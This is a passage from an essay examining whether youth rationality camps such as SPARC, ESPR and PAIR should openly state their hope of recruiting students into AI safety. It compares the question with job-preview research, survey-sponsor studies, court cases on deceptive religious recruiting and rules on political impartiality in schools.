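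Open Philanthropy, which funded ESPR, did not use Davey's phrase either. When it granted ESPR $340,000 in 2017, it expected the camp to direct about 40 students a year towards problems it considered important, but it did not say which ones. The text of the next grant, for $510,000, survives in Longterm Wiki's *European Summer Program on Rationality — General Support*. That grant was probably made in 2019, since Open Philanthropy wrote that ESPR had "recently" become independent of CFAR, and the camp moved to a new Czech organisation in 2019. Open Philanthropy described this grant as part of its work on "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction".

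That phrase describes a category in the funder's budget. It does not show that ESPR's instructors saw themselves as building such a community, and Shen recalled staff with quite different goals. But ESPR's staff reviewed this text too, so they knew how the funder classified the money. The two grants totaled $850,000. The EA Forum's total of $510,000 seems to omit the first, which Open Philanthropy paid through CFAR.

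Applicants could learn something about the staff's interests from their biographies. ESPR told readers that one instructor, Anna Gajdova, also helped run a research program on making AI systems beneficial, but applicants would have to guess whether that work was connected to the camp's purpose.

ESPR's organisers also admit that a list of topics tells applicants fairly little. They say alumni consistently report that the classes "aren't the point" and more often credit the other participants and the atmosphere. In their 2026 call, the organisers said something similar about both ESPR and PAIR and listed some themes students had appreciated, including "Caring about things is good, actually" and "What's stopping you?". An applicant can gather that the staff hope to influence how students live as well as what they know. The organisers did not say there whether they hope students will care about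 anything in particular.

### PAIR as a separate AI camp

FABRIC created a separate camp, PAIR, for students who want more AI. *Apply now to rationality camps* announced it in 2023 as a new program on AI and cognition alongside the "classic" ESPR. A later call, *Ages 16-21 Apply to PAIR and ESPR*, distinguished the two as "PAIR on AI & Reasoning. ESPR on Everything, including AI and Reasoning". FABRIC has also run a camp in Taiwan and runs another jointly with SPARC, so the European and American organisers still work together.

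At PAIR, students learn how current AI systems work, study mathematical theories of the human mind and compare the two. PAIR says they need basic programming skills. Morning classes have covered information theory, "predictive processing" (the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense) and "loss landscapes" (how a model's error changes as its internal settings change). Students spend afternoons and evenings on projects and other activities.

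Anyone who reads this will expect AI content, but not necessarily an AI-risk agenda. Every subject on PAIR's list would be just as useful for making AI systems more powerful as for making them safer, and applicants cannot learn from PAIR's FAQ whether FABRIC hopes they will make AI safer. PAIR also isn't the kind of separation that CFAR's donors asked for in 2016, because it shares its organisers and application form with ESPR, which still teaches AI.

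### Carina Initiatives

ESPR's 2026 FAQ is more direct about funding than SPARC's home page. In an unofficial copy of the FAQ, ESPR credits Carina Initiatives with keeping "the programs" free. The plural suggests that Carina also pays for PAIR. If so, PAIR's own FAQ probably leaves out Carina's name by mistake.

A family that looked up Carina would find a foundation whose purpose is close to what ESPR advertises. Carina Initiatives says its goal is a better system for developing mathematical talent in the United States, one that "sends more kids from more communities to the frontiers of science and technology". It supports organisations including National Math Camps and Brilliant, which offers online mathematics courses. A Prague nonprofit with a camp in Somerset does not obviously fit that US focus, but according to the funding directory Grantable, Carina also backs "select international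 efforts to build math talent systems".

Carina Initiatives wrote in a job advertisement that AI had put humanity on the edge of an unprecedented technological revolution, and that people had not managed earlier ones gracefully. It proposed education as the remedy, especially in mathematics and computer science, so that more people understand AI. Carina did not discuss human extinction there or ask anyone to work on AI safety.

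These are general statements of purpose, and Carina may have had more specific reasons for supporting ESPR. But on the evidence, the funder's hopes match the camp's advertisement much more closely in 2026 than they did under Open Philanthropy. In the FAQ, the organisers still don't say what they themselves hope for. They tell parents that staff meet minors at the airport and that the team includes people trained in first aid and crisis intervention, but on the instructors' motives they say only that the instructors "enjoy teaching, learning and figuring things out".

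### What former students remember

Evan Chen attended SPARC in 2013 and 2014 and returned as a counsellor in 2015. In *Things SPARC*, he estimated that a quarter of the life skills he regularly used came from the camp. He remembered classes on probability, posture, finding out why you avoid things such as exercise, and expanding your comfort zone, for which he learned to climb trees. He listed about a dozen lasting benefits, including better use of his time, more reflection and a group of friends who liked to think about thinking. He did not mention AI or effective altruism.

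This is good evidence that in those years SPARC taught what it advertised. It is weak evidence about later camps, because Chen left before Open Philanthropy's first grant.

The former student who recommended the camp in *SPARC applications are now live* was just as enthusiastic, finding it "sufficiently incredible" to want to tell other high-school students about it. The writer valued meeting peers with shared interests and did not seem to resent the camp's origins in AI alignment and effective altruism. But the writer regularly read LessWrong, where people constantly discuss AI risk, and was addressing similar readers, so a student from a school mathematics club might have felt differently.

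Homerton College recommends ESPR because several current Cambridge students have attended and praised it. FABRIC has almost 400 alumni, and ESPR describes them as composing music, founding companies, researching AI and writing science fiction. It gives no figure for any of these, and readers can't tell how many alumni went into AI safety or whether those who did had planned to before the camp.

Critical accounts from former students are harder to find. Shen's is the most detailed, but he wrote it as both a former student and a staff member, and he mostly criticised organisation, such as the difficulty of evaluating participants. None of these four accounts comes from a student who felt deceived, but that is weak evidence that no students did. People who write publicly about a camp usually loved it, and a teenager put off by a talk on existential risk would have little reason to publish anything.

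In March 2018 Chen added a warning to his recommendation, saying that his description seemed much less accurate than it had a few years before, partly because his own values had changed and partly because SPARC had "changed direction substantially" since 2015. In the meantime, the camp had received its first money from the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy and had taught the AI classes that Davey listed. Chen did not say what the new direction was, so the change may have had nothing to do with AI.

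## How naming AI risk changes who applies

Organisers might leave AI risk off a home page because they expect the subject to deter applicants. If they are right, the harm from naming it depends on who stays away. If those students would never have taken up AI safety, the camp loses few recruits to the field, though it may lose some of its best mathematicians.

No published study appears to have advertised the same reasoning course to similar people with and without mentioning its AI-safety aim. The evidence consists of remarks by a few people close to CFAR, some facts about two camps with different names, and experiments on job advertisements and surveys.

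### People who were wary of AI

The participant who went to CFAR's May 2016 workshop partly because it was separate from MIRI explained why in a comment under *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*. They were "super skeptical" of much of MIRI's work on AI. They were also embarrassed by it, because AI safety had "a huge image problem" in their social group. When they mentioned rationalists, the reply they most feared was "oh, the basilisk people?" (The basilisk is a thought experiment, notorious on LessWrong, about a future AI that punishes people who did not help create it.)

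An organiser could reduce the scepticism by promising to give critics of AI safety a fair hearing, but this wouldn't help with the embarrassment, since friends would hear only the name of the course.

This participant enjoyed the workshop, followed MIRI's work with interest and was "prepared to be convinced" by the argument about AI. An explicit label might therefore have lost CFAR a receptive participant. The participant suspected that others felt the same way but did not know how many.

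The supporters who urged Salamon to keep CFAR neutral, so that wary people would still come, were already convinced that AI safety mattered, so they were guessing how other people would react. Their advice was also ambiguous, because CFAR could have followed it either by giving up its AI-safety aim or by keeping the aim and no longer mentioning it. Wary people could attend without being misled if CFAR gave up the aim. Otherwise, they would come because they didn't know about it, which is what the critics complain of.

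A commenter under *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* thought that CFAR had done a lot to attract people to the rationalist community around San Francisco and expected the new mission to make this harder. Someone replied that a smaller intake would be fine, and arguably better, if the people who did come were "selected harder for being relevant to AI safety". Another commenter doubted that CFAR had attracted so many people, since plenty of those at the San Francisco meetup had no connection with it.

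Naming AI risk explicitly can also discourage people who support the cause but conclude that the course is not for them. One commenter knew people suited to policy, networking and management work who would never do technical AI safety research, and was unsure whether CFAR wanted such people. Someone apparently speaking for CFAR replied that it would love to help them train. CFAR could have kept such applicants by adding a sentence to its announcement, so unclear writing accounts for some of the discouragement that seems to come from disclosure.

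All this testimony dates from 2016. Ten years later, Pivotal, a research fellowship for people who want a career in AI safety, says it typically accepts about 3 per cent of applicants and puts similar programs between 1 and 5 per cent. SPAR, which matches aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors for three months, offered more than 80 projects for autumn 2025, nearly twice as many as in its previous round, and expected to accept more than 200 people. A program can clearly fill its places under an open AI-safety label. But these programs are aimed at people who have already chosen the field or are seriously considering it, so their popularity is weak evidence of how a 16-year-old who likes number theory and has never thought about AI risk would respond to the label.

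### PAIR and ESPR

FABRIC's two camps are the closest thing to a natural comparison, because they share a team and an application form but only PAIR has AI in its name. However, FABRIC does not give application numbers in its calls or FAQs. Attendance is not a substitute, because each camp has room for only about 30 students, whether 60 apply or 600. PAIR is on its fourth annual program in 2026, so evidently enough students want to attend to keep it going.

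If FABRIC released the application forms, the most interesting students would be those who applied only to ESPR. Some of them might dislike the subject of AI, but others might have skipped PAIR because it expects applicants to be able to program a binary search from scratch in their favourite language. The two camps also run in different weeks, and only PAIR accepts 20- and 21-year-olds. A fair comparison would need students under 20 who could program and were free for both camps. Even then, it would miss anyone who saw AI mentioned on FABRIC's website and left without opening the form.

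A deeper limitation of the comparison is that PAIR's name discloses the camp's subject but not its aim. When ESPR announced the first PAIR in 2023, it said alumni should be better able to think about AI independently, understand current research and come up with their own ideas or projects. Application numbers could therefore show whether "AI" attracts mathematically gifted teenagers, but not how they respond to a camp that openly hopes some of them will work on AI safety.

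Being open about AI risk may also attract fewer extra applicants than organisers expect. SPARC's home page does not mention AI, but SPARC tells donors that its students are interested in mechanistic interpretability, so some students who care about AI evidently already find the camp.

FABRIC could run a better test by randomly showing each visitor to its website either a neutral or a candid description. It would then tell every successful applicant the aim before they accept a place. If 10 per cent of visitors applied after reading the neutral description and 7 per cent after reading the candid one, FABRIC would need about 1,350 visitors for each version to meet the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference). A camp for 30 students may struggle to get that many visitors in a season, but several camps could pool their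 results.

### Realistic job previews

Employers also have to decide how much to tell applicants. An overly cheerful advertisement attracts more people, some of whom leave when they discover what the job is like. A realistic job preview is a booklet, video or conversation that describes the bad side of a job as well as the good.

*Too Legit to Quit?* (Solove, 2015) reviews about sixty years of research on realistic job previews. In a 1956 study, Weitz gave some insurance agents a realistic booklet about the job and others the usual recruiting booklet. Over the first six months, turnover was 30 per cent lower among those who got the realistic one.

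Later results were much weaker. McEvoy and Cascio published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, in 1985, as did Premack and Wanous. Phillips published a third, and Earnest, Allen and Landis published a fourth in 2011. The table gives the correlations that Solove reports, corrected for statistical artefacts. A negative correlation means that people who received a preview had lower expectations or were less likely to leave.

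| Meta-analysis | Initial expectations | Voluntary turnover | All turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| McEvoy and Cascio (1985) | not studied | not reported | −.09 |
| Premack and Wanous (1985) | −.17 | not reported | −.06 |
| Phillips (1998) | −.18 | −.06 | −.05 |
| Earnest and colleagues (2011) | −.12 | −.07 | −.04 |

These effects are small. If half the staff would otherwise leave, a correlation of −.07 means about seven fewer leavers per hundred employees. Solove's own study of call-centre employees found a turnover difference in the expected direction, but it was too small to be statistically significant.

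Whether previews drive applicants away matters more for the reasoning programs, and the studies disagree on this. *Effects of realistic job previews on multiple organizational outcomes* (Phillips, 1998) pooled 40 studies and found that applicants who received a preview were less likely to drop out of recruitment. According to Solove, Premack and Wanous as well as Earnest and colleagues found that previews made applicants who saw a poor match more likely to withdraw. Wanous found in a 1978 study that previews made no difference to whether people accepted the job. Employers may therefore lose some applicants by being candid, but a large and general loss would probably have shown up more consistently.

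Candour also affects what applicants think of the employer. QIC-WD's *Realistic Job Previews*, a 2020 research summary for child-welfare agencies, reports that in field experiments previews made an organisation seem more honest but less attractive. It advises care for employers that already have too few applicants, and suggests they could give the preview shortly after hiring instead. Earnest and colleagues found that previews given after hiring reduced turnover slightly more than those given before.

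That compromise is tolerable in an office, where a new employee can resign and go home the same evening. At a residential camp, it would mean telling students about the aim after they arrive, when leaving is hardest. A camp worried about losing applicants could instead explain the aim when it offers a place, before the family accepts, and would then learn how many people declined.

Studies of job previews probably understate how many people an explicit AI-safety aim would deter from a rationality camp, for three reasons. Most people who see a preview have already applied, so the studies largely miss those who would never have applied. Previews also describe the work, such as night shifts or rude customers, rather than the employer's hopes for the staff. Finally, most job applicants need a job, whereas attending a camp is optional.

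Earnest and colleagues expected job previews to have less effect after 1994, once applicants could research employers on the internet, but found no such decline. People seem to respond to what an organisation tells them directly, even when they could have found much of it elsewhere. This is relevant to the argument that families could have looked up a camp's funders themselves.

### Survey topics and sponsors

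A survey invitation resembles a camp advertisement in that people decide whether to take part after reading a few lines about the subject and the sender. In *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004) tested how much the subject matters, using surveys on five topics, two levels of incentive, and samples from five populations whose interests they could predict. *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error* summarises the result as showing that people are more likely to respond when the topic interests them.

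Groves and his colleagues also predicted that money would narrow the gap between interested and uninterested people. If courses work similarly, naming AI risk would have less effect on who applies to SPARC, where students get for free a place that costs up to about $5,000, than on who applies to CFAR, where participants pay.

*Support for the Survey Sponsor and Nonresponse Bias* reports another experiment, in which researchers mailed a survey to people whose level of support for the March of Dimes, an American health charity, they already knew. The letter named either the charity or the University of Michigan as the sponsor. More people answered when it named the university. Supporters of the charity were more likely than others to reply, by the same margin in both groups, but the answers were less representative when the letter named the charity.

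The margin stayed the same while the bias grew, and some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose half the people on the mailing list support the charity. The university's letter gets replies from 50 per cent of supporters and 40 per cent of the rest, while the charity's letter gets replies from 35 and 25 per cent. The gap is ten points for both letters, but supporters make up 56 per cent of those who answer the university and 58 per cent of those who answer the charity.

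If camps work in the same way, organisers who named the cause would lose some applicants who support it as well as some who don't, and those who remained would lean further towards it. A neutral name would not produce a neutral group either. FABRIC, for example, advertises its camps on LessWrong, and many of the teenagers who read that site have already come across the argument about AI risk.

Naming AI risk may have only a small effect on who applies. In *The Impact of Partisan Sponsorship on Political Surveys*, Tourangeau, Presser and Sun (2014) say that recent research had found the effects of framing "often quite modest", despite a widespread belief that revealing a survey's topic or sponsor badly distorts the results. The effect could differ for a ten-day camp, since a questionnaire takes only minutes. A family might pay less attention to one phrase in an advertisement, or might care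 far more about who is behind the camp.

### A break-even example

These invented figures illustrate what an organiser would need to know. A neutral notice for a reasoning course draws 100 applicants, 30 of whom would stay away if they knew the organisers hoped to recruit for AI safety. An explicit notice loses those 30 and gains *n* newcomers who would have ignored the neutral one. Suppose everyone who applies gets a place, 5 per cent of the 30 would later have entered AI safety, and 20 per cent of the newcomers will.

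The explicit notice loses the organisers 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 recruits among the applicants it deters and gains them 0.2 × *n* among the *n* newcomers it attracts. The loss and gain are equal when *n* = 1.5 ÷ 0.2 = 7.5. With eight newcomers, the course gets slightly more recruits with the notice than without it, even though it has 22 fewer applicants.

The result depends heavily on the first percentage. If the wary applicants were mostly like the participant from May 2016, who was sceptical but willing to be convinced, perhaps 15 per cent of them would enter the field. The organisers would then need 22.5 newcomers to break even. None of the three programs has published the figures needed to estimate either percentage.

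A camp with more applicants than places can gain recruits by naming AI risk in its notice, because the applicants this puts off are less likely to go into AI safety. Suppose the camp picks 30 students by lot, and 10 per cent of the 70 applicants who would not be put off would go into AI safety. Under the neutral notice, the average across all 100 applicants is 8.5 per cent, so the camp can expect about 2.6 recruits. Under the explicit notice, it fills its 30 places from those 70 and can expect three, even if the notice attracts no new applicants.

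An organisation that depends on fees also has to consider lost income. With 22 fewer customers, CFAR would lose $44,000 at its lowest fee of $2,000, whatever happened to its recruiting. The example also counts only recruits, whereas Salamon's stated aim was better thinking about AI, and a course may produce less of that if sceptics stop coming. However, a declared aim may help the people who do come to work together.

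The 30 wary applicants are a loss to a recruiter, but they also show that the aim was a material fact, since knowing it would have changed their decision. An organiser therefore can't excuse withholding the aim by pointing out how many applicants disclosure would put off.

Some people would stay away for reasons an organiser finds silly, such as a fear of jokes about Roko's basilisk. But they are spending their holiday and often their own money, and they are entitled to care what their friends think. Other people would apply only if the notice named AI risk, because a neutral notice gives them no reason to come. They too are evidence that the aim matters to people deciding whether to apply.

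On the original figures, 28 or 29 of the 30 wary applicants would never have gone into AI safety. The neutral notice would have left all 30 unaware of the AI-risk agenda and gained the organisers only one or two recruits.

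## Disclosure rules in religious outreach

Religious groups have also kept their names out of invitations. In early 1979 David Molko, a recent law graduate, spent 12 days with a group in northern California before a member told him it was part of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church. He learned that the group had hidden this because people who had heard bad stories about the Church tended not to listen if they knew its name beforehand. Molko later sued, and the California Supreme Court had to decide whether recruiting people this way could be fraud.

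### Molko v. Holy Spirit Association

The California Supreme Court's decision in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988) describes how two Unification Church members approached Molko, then 27, at a San Francisco bus stop. They said they lived in an "international community" of socially conscious people and invited him to dinner. When he asked whether they had a religious connection, they said no. After dinner they pressed him to join a van leaving within minutes for Boonville. They presented Boonville as a country retreat, but the Church used it to indoctrinate recruits.

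Exercise, lectures and group discussions filled each day at Boonville, and a member went with Molko everywhere, even to the bathroom. On his second day he asked again about religion and got the same answer. When he learned the truth he was confused and angry, but he agreed to stay. He later gave the Church $6,000 and formally joined.

Tracy Leal, a 19-year-old student, was changing buses in San Francisco when recruiters invited her to dinner. She told them she did not want to get involved with a religious group. They replied that their members "all came from different religious backgrounds", which may have been true but did not address her concern. At Boonville she asked whether they were "Moonies". A director said no, they were a Christian group "keeping quiet about it for a while" to avoid frightening people. She learned which church it was 22 days after the first meeting, and she too stayed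 and joined. Both left only after deprogrammers working for their parents abducted them and talked them out of their new faith.

Under California law, a fraud claim requires a misrepresentation (which can include concealment or nondisclosure), knowledge that it is false, intent that the other person rely on it, justifiable reliance and resulting damage. For the purposes of the hearing, the Church conceded that its members had knowingly lied to Molko and Leal about who they were in order to get them to come and to stay. It disputed only reliance, arguing that both had known the Church's identity before they formally joined and so could not have joined because of the lie.

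Lower courts had accepted this and dismissed the case without a trial. The state's Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to one, as the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting* reported. Molko and Leal argued that by the time they heard the truth, intense indoctrination had left them unable to refuse. The judges noted that experts disagreed about whether "brainwashing" exists and, without trying to settle the matter, held that a jury should decide whether it had happened to these two people. A jury would also have to decide whether the forms Molko and Leal signed before leaving for Boonville had named the Church, as the Church claimed. The ruling allowed the fraud claims to proceed but did not find that the Church had defrauded anyone.

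In its reasoning about consent, the court compared the Church with monasteries, where novices knowingly submit to strong influence. Molko and Leal said the Church had put them under similar influence without their knowledge or consent. The judges considered this dangerous enough to give the state a compelling interest in preventing it.

On religious freedom, the court distinguished belief, which the US Constitution protects absolutely, from conduct, which the state may regulate if its reasons are strong enough. The judges accepted that the Church would gain fewer converts if it could be held liable, because some people would stay away once they knew who was inviting them. But members could still worship, preach in the street and raise money. The Church would lose at most "one questionable avenue" for finding new members.

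The court also considered legal scholar Richard Delgado's proposal that anyone seeking converts should first have to obtain informed consent, meaning voluntary agreement by a competent person who has been told and understood the material facts. The judges thought that requiring a religion to give out information about itself would burden it more than holding it liable for fraud. They therefore let churches decide what to explain about themselves, provided they did not trick people into an atmosphere of coercive persuasion.

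One sentence of the opinion extends the same liability to a group "espousing a political or social cause" if it deceives someone into unknowingly submitting to coercive persuasion. A critic of the reasoning programs could quote that sentence, but would have to show both deception and coercion.

### The dissent and the self-improvement course

Judge Carl Anderson agreed with the majority that Leal had no claim for false imprisonment, because she had been free to leave and feared only that her family would go to Hell. He disagreed about the fraud. In his view, Molko and Leal had joined because the group met personal needs. Molko was thinking about the meaning of his life and liked the people, while Leal wanted affection and a community. He also thought they had not lost their judgment, since Molko once threatened to hit a member who was following him and kept several thousand dollars that he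 never mentioned to the Church.

Anderson also doubted that any court could tell brainwashing from conversion. Respectable monasteries also use isolation, fasting, guilt and strict obedience, and a court couldn't ask whether these had produced real faith without judging the faith itself. He thought any restriction on such recruiting should come from the legislature.

A law review article by Shapiro gives an example that closely resembles the bait-and-switch charge. A recruiter invites a guest to what sounds like a self-improvement course, then uses a banquet and lectures to convert the guest to a religion. According to Shapiro, the deceptive introduction doesn't matter as long as the guest can still adopt the belief as their own after learning the truth.

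This is a good answer to whether the convert's faith is genuine, but it doesn't address the harm to a guest who loses an evening because of a lie and then rejects the religion.

The ruling divided religious organisations. The Los Angeles Times' *Groups Debate Impact of 'Moonie' Court Ruling on Mainline Religions* reported that the National Council of Churches warned against letting judges regulate recruitment, while the Jewish Federation Council of Greater Los Angeles supported Molko and Leal and praised the distinction between belief and conduct. In a *Brief Amicus Curiae* to the US Supreme Court, supporters of an appeal objected to liability for the "sincere, nonviolent conversion practices" of a genuine religion. The Supreme Court turned away the Church's appeal without comment, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported.

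### Shincheonji in the South Korean courts

Courts in South Korea have been more lenient. Shincheonji, a Christian movement founded there in 1984, long recruited through Bible classes that did not mention its name. Massimo Introvigne, an Italian sociologist of religion who is sympathetic to the group, writes that members admitted to some concealment and blamed it on hostile media and campaigns against them. They also cited a biblical passage in which the Lord comes "as a thief in the night".

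Three former members sued. According to *Deception, New Religious Movements, and Claims for Damages*, the Seosan branch of Daejeon District Court rejected most of their claims in January 2020 but awarded one of them 5 million won ($4,173). In March 2022 an appeal court again found partly for one plaintiff and against the other two, a father and child. That August the Supreme Court of Korea (2022) upheld the dismissal of their claims against individual members, but set aside the third plaintiff's award and sent that claim back for a new decision.

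Introvigne describes the judgment as a victory for Shincheonji but doesn't mention the appeal court or that the case went back to it. He also says the plaintiff who won in 2020 had spent more than six years in the movement. The plaintiff who won on appeal first took its classes in May 2016 and left in October 2018, so either Introvigne's figure is wrong or the two courts found for different people.

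The Supreme Court reasoned that religious freedom includes the freedom to seek converts, but that missionaries must respect the other person's freedom to choose. Mission work is unlawful if its purpose and methods go beyond what society can accept and it also takes away that freedom. To decide whether a person lost the freedom to choose, courts should consider their age, education and social experience, including any earlier religious life. They should also consider the person's relationship with the missionary, how the person came to choose the religion, and how their attitudes and life changed.

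The third plaintiff's claim fared badly under this test. The plaintiff, born in 1965, had attended church since childhood and worked as a civil servant for over 20 years before meeting two Shincheonji members in 2016. They offered to talk through personal worries, befriended the plaintiff, and introduced other members who posed as pastors or members of different churches. The judges said that people could reasonably condemn this conduct on social and ethical grounds. But after realising who the teachers were, the plaintiff took another six months of classes and then chose to join. The judges saw no sign of coercion or unexpected financial loss, and they did not think a short friendship had determined that choice.

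The courts were even more lenient about silence. The Supreme Court agreed with the appeal court that members who merely failed to mention that they belonged to Shincheonji had committed no civil wrong against the father and child.

The Californian and Korean judges both asked whether recruits could still choose freely after learning the truth. Under the FTC's first-contact rule, by contrast, using deception to secure the first meeting is enough for a violation. The judges' focus on recruits' choices also makes the law on religious outreach a weak guide to what organisers owe people who are never converted.

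A Japanese court put more weight on the deception. In April 2005 the Niigata District Court ordered the Unification Church to pay about 87 million yen to former members, according to Christian Today's *統一協会に8700万円の支払い命令 新潟地裁* (2005). The 35 plaintiffs, who had asked for about 335 million yen, said that recruiters had hidden the religious nature of their activities. The judge found that unlawful recruiting and indoctrination had violated their religious freedom and property rights. The Church also had members sell seals and vases and give it money, so the plaintiffs could claim larger losses than the Korean civil servant.

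Shincheonji has since begun using its name from the first contact. Introvigne explains that secrecy had created a vicious circle, because opponents cited it as proof that the group was devious, the press became more hostile, and members felt more need to hide. Peter Lineham, a New Zealand scholar who is critical of the group, confirmed in July 2022 that its advertisements there now named it very boldly. Neither gives figures for recruits gained or lost. A camp that left AI risk off its website to avoid suspicion could end up increasing suspicion in the same way.

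### Transcendental Meditation in schools

Course organisers who give their real name can still face complaints that they misdescribe what they teach. In Transcendental Meditation (TM), people silently repeat a sound called a mantra. Its teachers present it as a secular way to relax, but critics argue that its rituals and ideas come from Hinduism.

In *Malnak v. Yogi* (1979), a US federal appeals court ruled against an elective Transcendental Meditation course in New Jersey public schools. The organisers said the course was not religious, but the judges examined its textbook and an initiation ceremony at which the teacher chanted in Sanskrit and made offerings before a picture of a dead guru. They concluded that the schools had breached the US Constitution's Establishment Clause, which bars government from promoting religion.

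Nearly forty years later, the David Lynch Foundation, the late film director's charity for spreading TM, ran a program called Quiet Time in five Chicago public high schools between 2015 and 2019 as part of a study (Religion News Service, 2025). Students meditated for 15 minutes twice a day. The stated purpose was to reduce stress and the effects of trauma among students in high-crime areas.

Former students sued, alleging that the schools had made them take part in Hindu practices "without parental consent or full transparency" (India-West, *$2.6 Million Settlement Approved In Case Alleging Forced Hindu Meditation In Chicago*). The defendants replied that the program was not religious and that nobody had forced students to take part. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the main case, *Hudgins v. The David Lynch Foundation*, the judge let students sue as a group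 under the Establishment Clause but not under the Free Exercise Clause.

He never decided whether Quiet Time was religious, because the parties settled for $2.6 million and the court approved the deal in May 2025. The ABA Journal reported that the money would go to 773 students, but only 207 received any, according to The Center Square's *'Horrendous' religious freedom violation leads to payout by Chicago Public Schools* (2025). The lead plaintiff got $100,000 and the others got between $3,000 and $9,500 each. Another former student, Mariyah Green, had already settled separately for $150,000. The ABA Journal reported that after that settlement, the school district and the foundation stressed that no court had found them liable.

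The Establishment Clause restricts governments, so it would not apply to a private camp. It also isn't a rule about disclosure, and openly advertising Hindu worship would make a public school's legal position worse. But in reasoning courses, as in the TM cases, teachers and outsiders may sincerely disagree about what a technique is. A TM instructor may believe that the mantra is only a tool for relaxation, much as a CFAR instructor may believe that a class on expected value favours no cause. The judges in *Malnak* did not rely on the organisers' description and examined what students read and did. Doing the same is the best way to check whether a reasoning course is as general as its teachers think.

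### What religious codes ask of evangelists

Some religious bodies set themselves stricter standards than the courts do. In *Christian Witness in a Multi-Religious World* (2011), the World Council of Churches, the Vatican's council for interreligious dialogue and the World Evangelical Alliance jointly rejected deception and coercion as a betrayal of the gospel. They told Christians not to exploit poverty or reward conversion, and asked them to give anyone considering a change of religion enough time and freedom to reflect.

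The philosopher Elmer Thiessen, who defends proselytising against the view that it is always wrong, proposed a longer list of criteria in *The Ethics of Evangelism* (2011). Evangelists should respect the other person's dignity, appeal to reason, avoid physical, psychological and social pressure, and treat others as they would want other evangelists to treat them. They should also be truthful, which for Thiessen means not hiding their identity or their agenda.

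InterVarsity Christian Fellowship, which runs student groups at American universities, has a more concrete code of ethics for evangelists. Under the code, evangelists should reveal their identity and purpose, state their theological position and avoid false advertising. A student group that followed it could invite people to a free dinner with a talk on the meaning of life, but the group would have to say on the poster that Christians were giving the talk and hoped to interest people in Jesus.

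None of these documents has the force of law, and evangelists can sign a code and ignore it. But people who want to make converts wrote them, and they accept that a rule of candour will mean fewer converts. Critics of the reasoning programs can therefore appeal to a standard that committed recruiters have set for themselves.

Alpha, a course that began at an Anglican church in London, shows how little disclosure can involve. Guests share a meal, listen to a talk about Christianity and discuss it in small groups over several weeks. Churches advertise the course as an introduction to the Christian faith. They hardly need to add that they would be pleased if some guests became Christians, because guests can infer this from the subject and the hosts.

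PAIR looks like the equivalent of Alpha among the reasoning camps. However, an atheist invited to Alpha can guess what the hosts hope for, while a teenager can learn only the camp's subject from PAIR's name.

### Identity, affiliation and purpose

Evangelists can conceal who they are, which larger organisation they belong to, or what they hope their guests will do. The recruiters in Molko hid all three. The legal cases mostly concern identity and affiliation; only Thiessen and InterVarsity clearly cover the evangelist's purpose.

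The reasoning programs have been fairly open about their identity. CFAR, SPARC and ESPR all recruit under their own names, and nobody accuses their staff of posing as members of another group. Affiliation is less straightforward. Like Leal, the participant who went to CFAR's May 2016 workshop partly because it was separate from MIRI wanted to avoid a particular organisation. But that participant already knew about the ties to MIRI, while Leal's recruiters gave her false and evasive answers.

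The comparison with religious recruiting is strongest when it comes to motive. An organiser who leaves AI safety out of an advertisement because the subject would deter people has the same reason for silence as the Boonville director who was keeping quiet for a while. But the director also denied that his group were "Moonies" when Leal asked him directly. Asking is the one precaution a wary person can take, and a denial defeats it. Someone who only fails to mention a hope still leaves people able to ask about it, though this only helps those who think to do so.

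The settings also differ. Boonville's staff kept new guests under constant watch, repeated the same lectures every two days and urged people who wanted to leave to stay. Students at a reasoning camp also live with their teachers, far from home, but they know beforehand how long the program lasts, and at SPARC they could skip half the classes. Under the reasoning in *Molko*, a claim against a camp would probably fail for lack of coercive persuasion, even if a court thought the advertisement was misleading.

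A camp could satisfy the Korean judges by not lying, but it would breach InterVarsity's code if its directors hoped to recruit students for AI safety and did not say so. The code suits a summer camp better, because the judges were deciding when a missionary should pay damages, and most people expect someone looking after their child to do more than avoid liability.

The students' age matters too. The Korean plaintiff, who was about 50, lost partly because of long experience of work and church life. A 16-year-old at SPARC has no comparable experience of being recruited, so a court applying the same test would have less reason to assume that the student could see what the teachers wanted and resist it.

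## Disclosure rules in political and sponsored education

Schools have long had to decide how far teachers may go in persuading teenagers of a political view. Their older pupils are the same age as the students at SPARC and ESPR but have much less choice about attending. Teachers in Germany and England may hold strong political opinions, and may sometimes share them with pupils, but they may not teach only one side.

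### Teaching both sides

In 1976 German specialists in political education, who disagreed deeply about what the subject was for, met in the small town of Beutelsbach. They did not settle that disagreement, but they turned out to share some principles about how to teach. Hans-Georg Wehling, who took the minutes, put a question mark in the title of his 1977 summary because he was only proposing a consensus. German civics teachers have since generally accepted it, and the federal agency for civic education, the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung (2016), has reprinted his text. The Beutelsbach Consensus has three principles:

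1. Teachers must not overwhelm students, for example by taking them by surprise, to get them to adopt the "right" opinions.
2. Teachers must present as controversial whatever scholars and politicians disagree about.
3. Teachers should help students work out where their own interests lie in a political situation and how they might influence it.

A teacher who favours a wealth tax can tell the class so, as long as she also teaches the case against it properly and students can disagree with her without losing marks.

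CFAR's class on Hamming questions fits the third principle if participants choose the most important problem based on their own goals, but not if the instructor has already decided that the answer is AI. A mentor comes close to breaking the ban on overwhelming students by waiting until the fourth evening, when a student is tired and surrounded by new friends, to make the case for a career in AI safety.

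Hardly anyone in German education defends indoctrination, so people argue about which lessons count as indoctrination. Someone also has to decide which disputes are real enough to teach as disputes. AI risk clearly qualifies, because well-informed researchers openly disagree about how large it is.

England has put similar principles into law. Section 406 of the *Education Act 1996* requires head teachers, governing bodies and local authorities to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in teaching. Section 407 requires them to take reasonable steps to give pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views whenever political issues come up. Independent schools have equivalent duties.

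The Department for Education explains these duties in *Political impartiality in schools*, guidance it updated in March 2025. The guidance takes its definition of "partisan" from *Dimmock* (2007), a case about the government's plan to send Al Gore's climate film to schools. The judge thought "one-sided" was the best synonym. Charities and campaign groups, like political parties, can hold partisan views. Teachers do not have to give every opinion equal time to be balanced, but they should be "fair and dispassionate".

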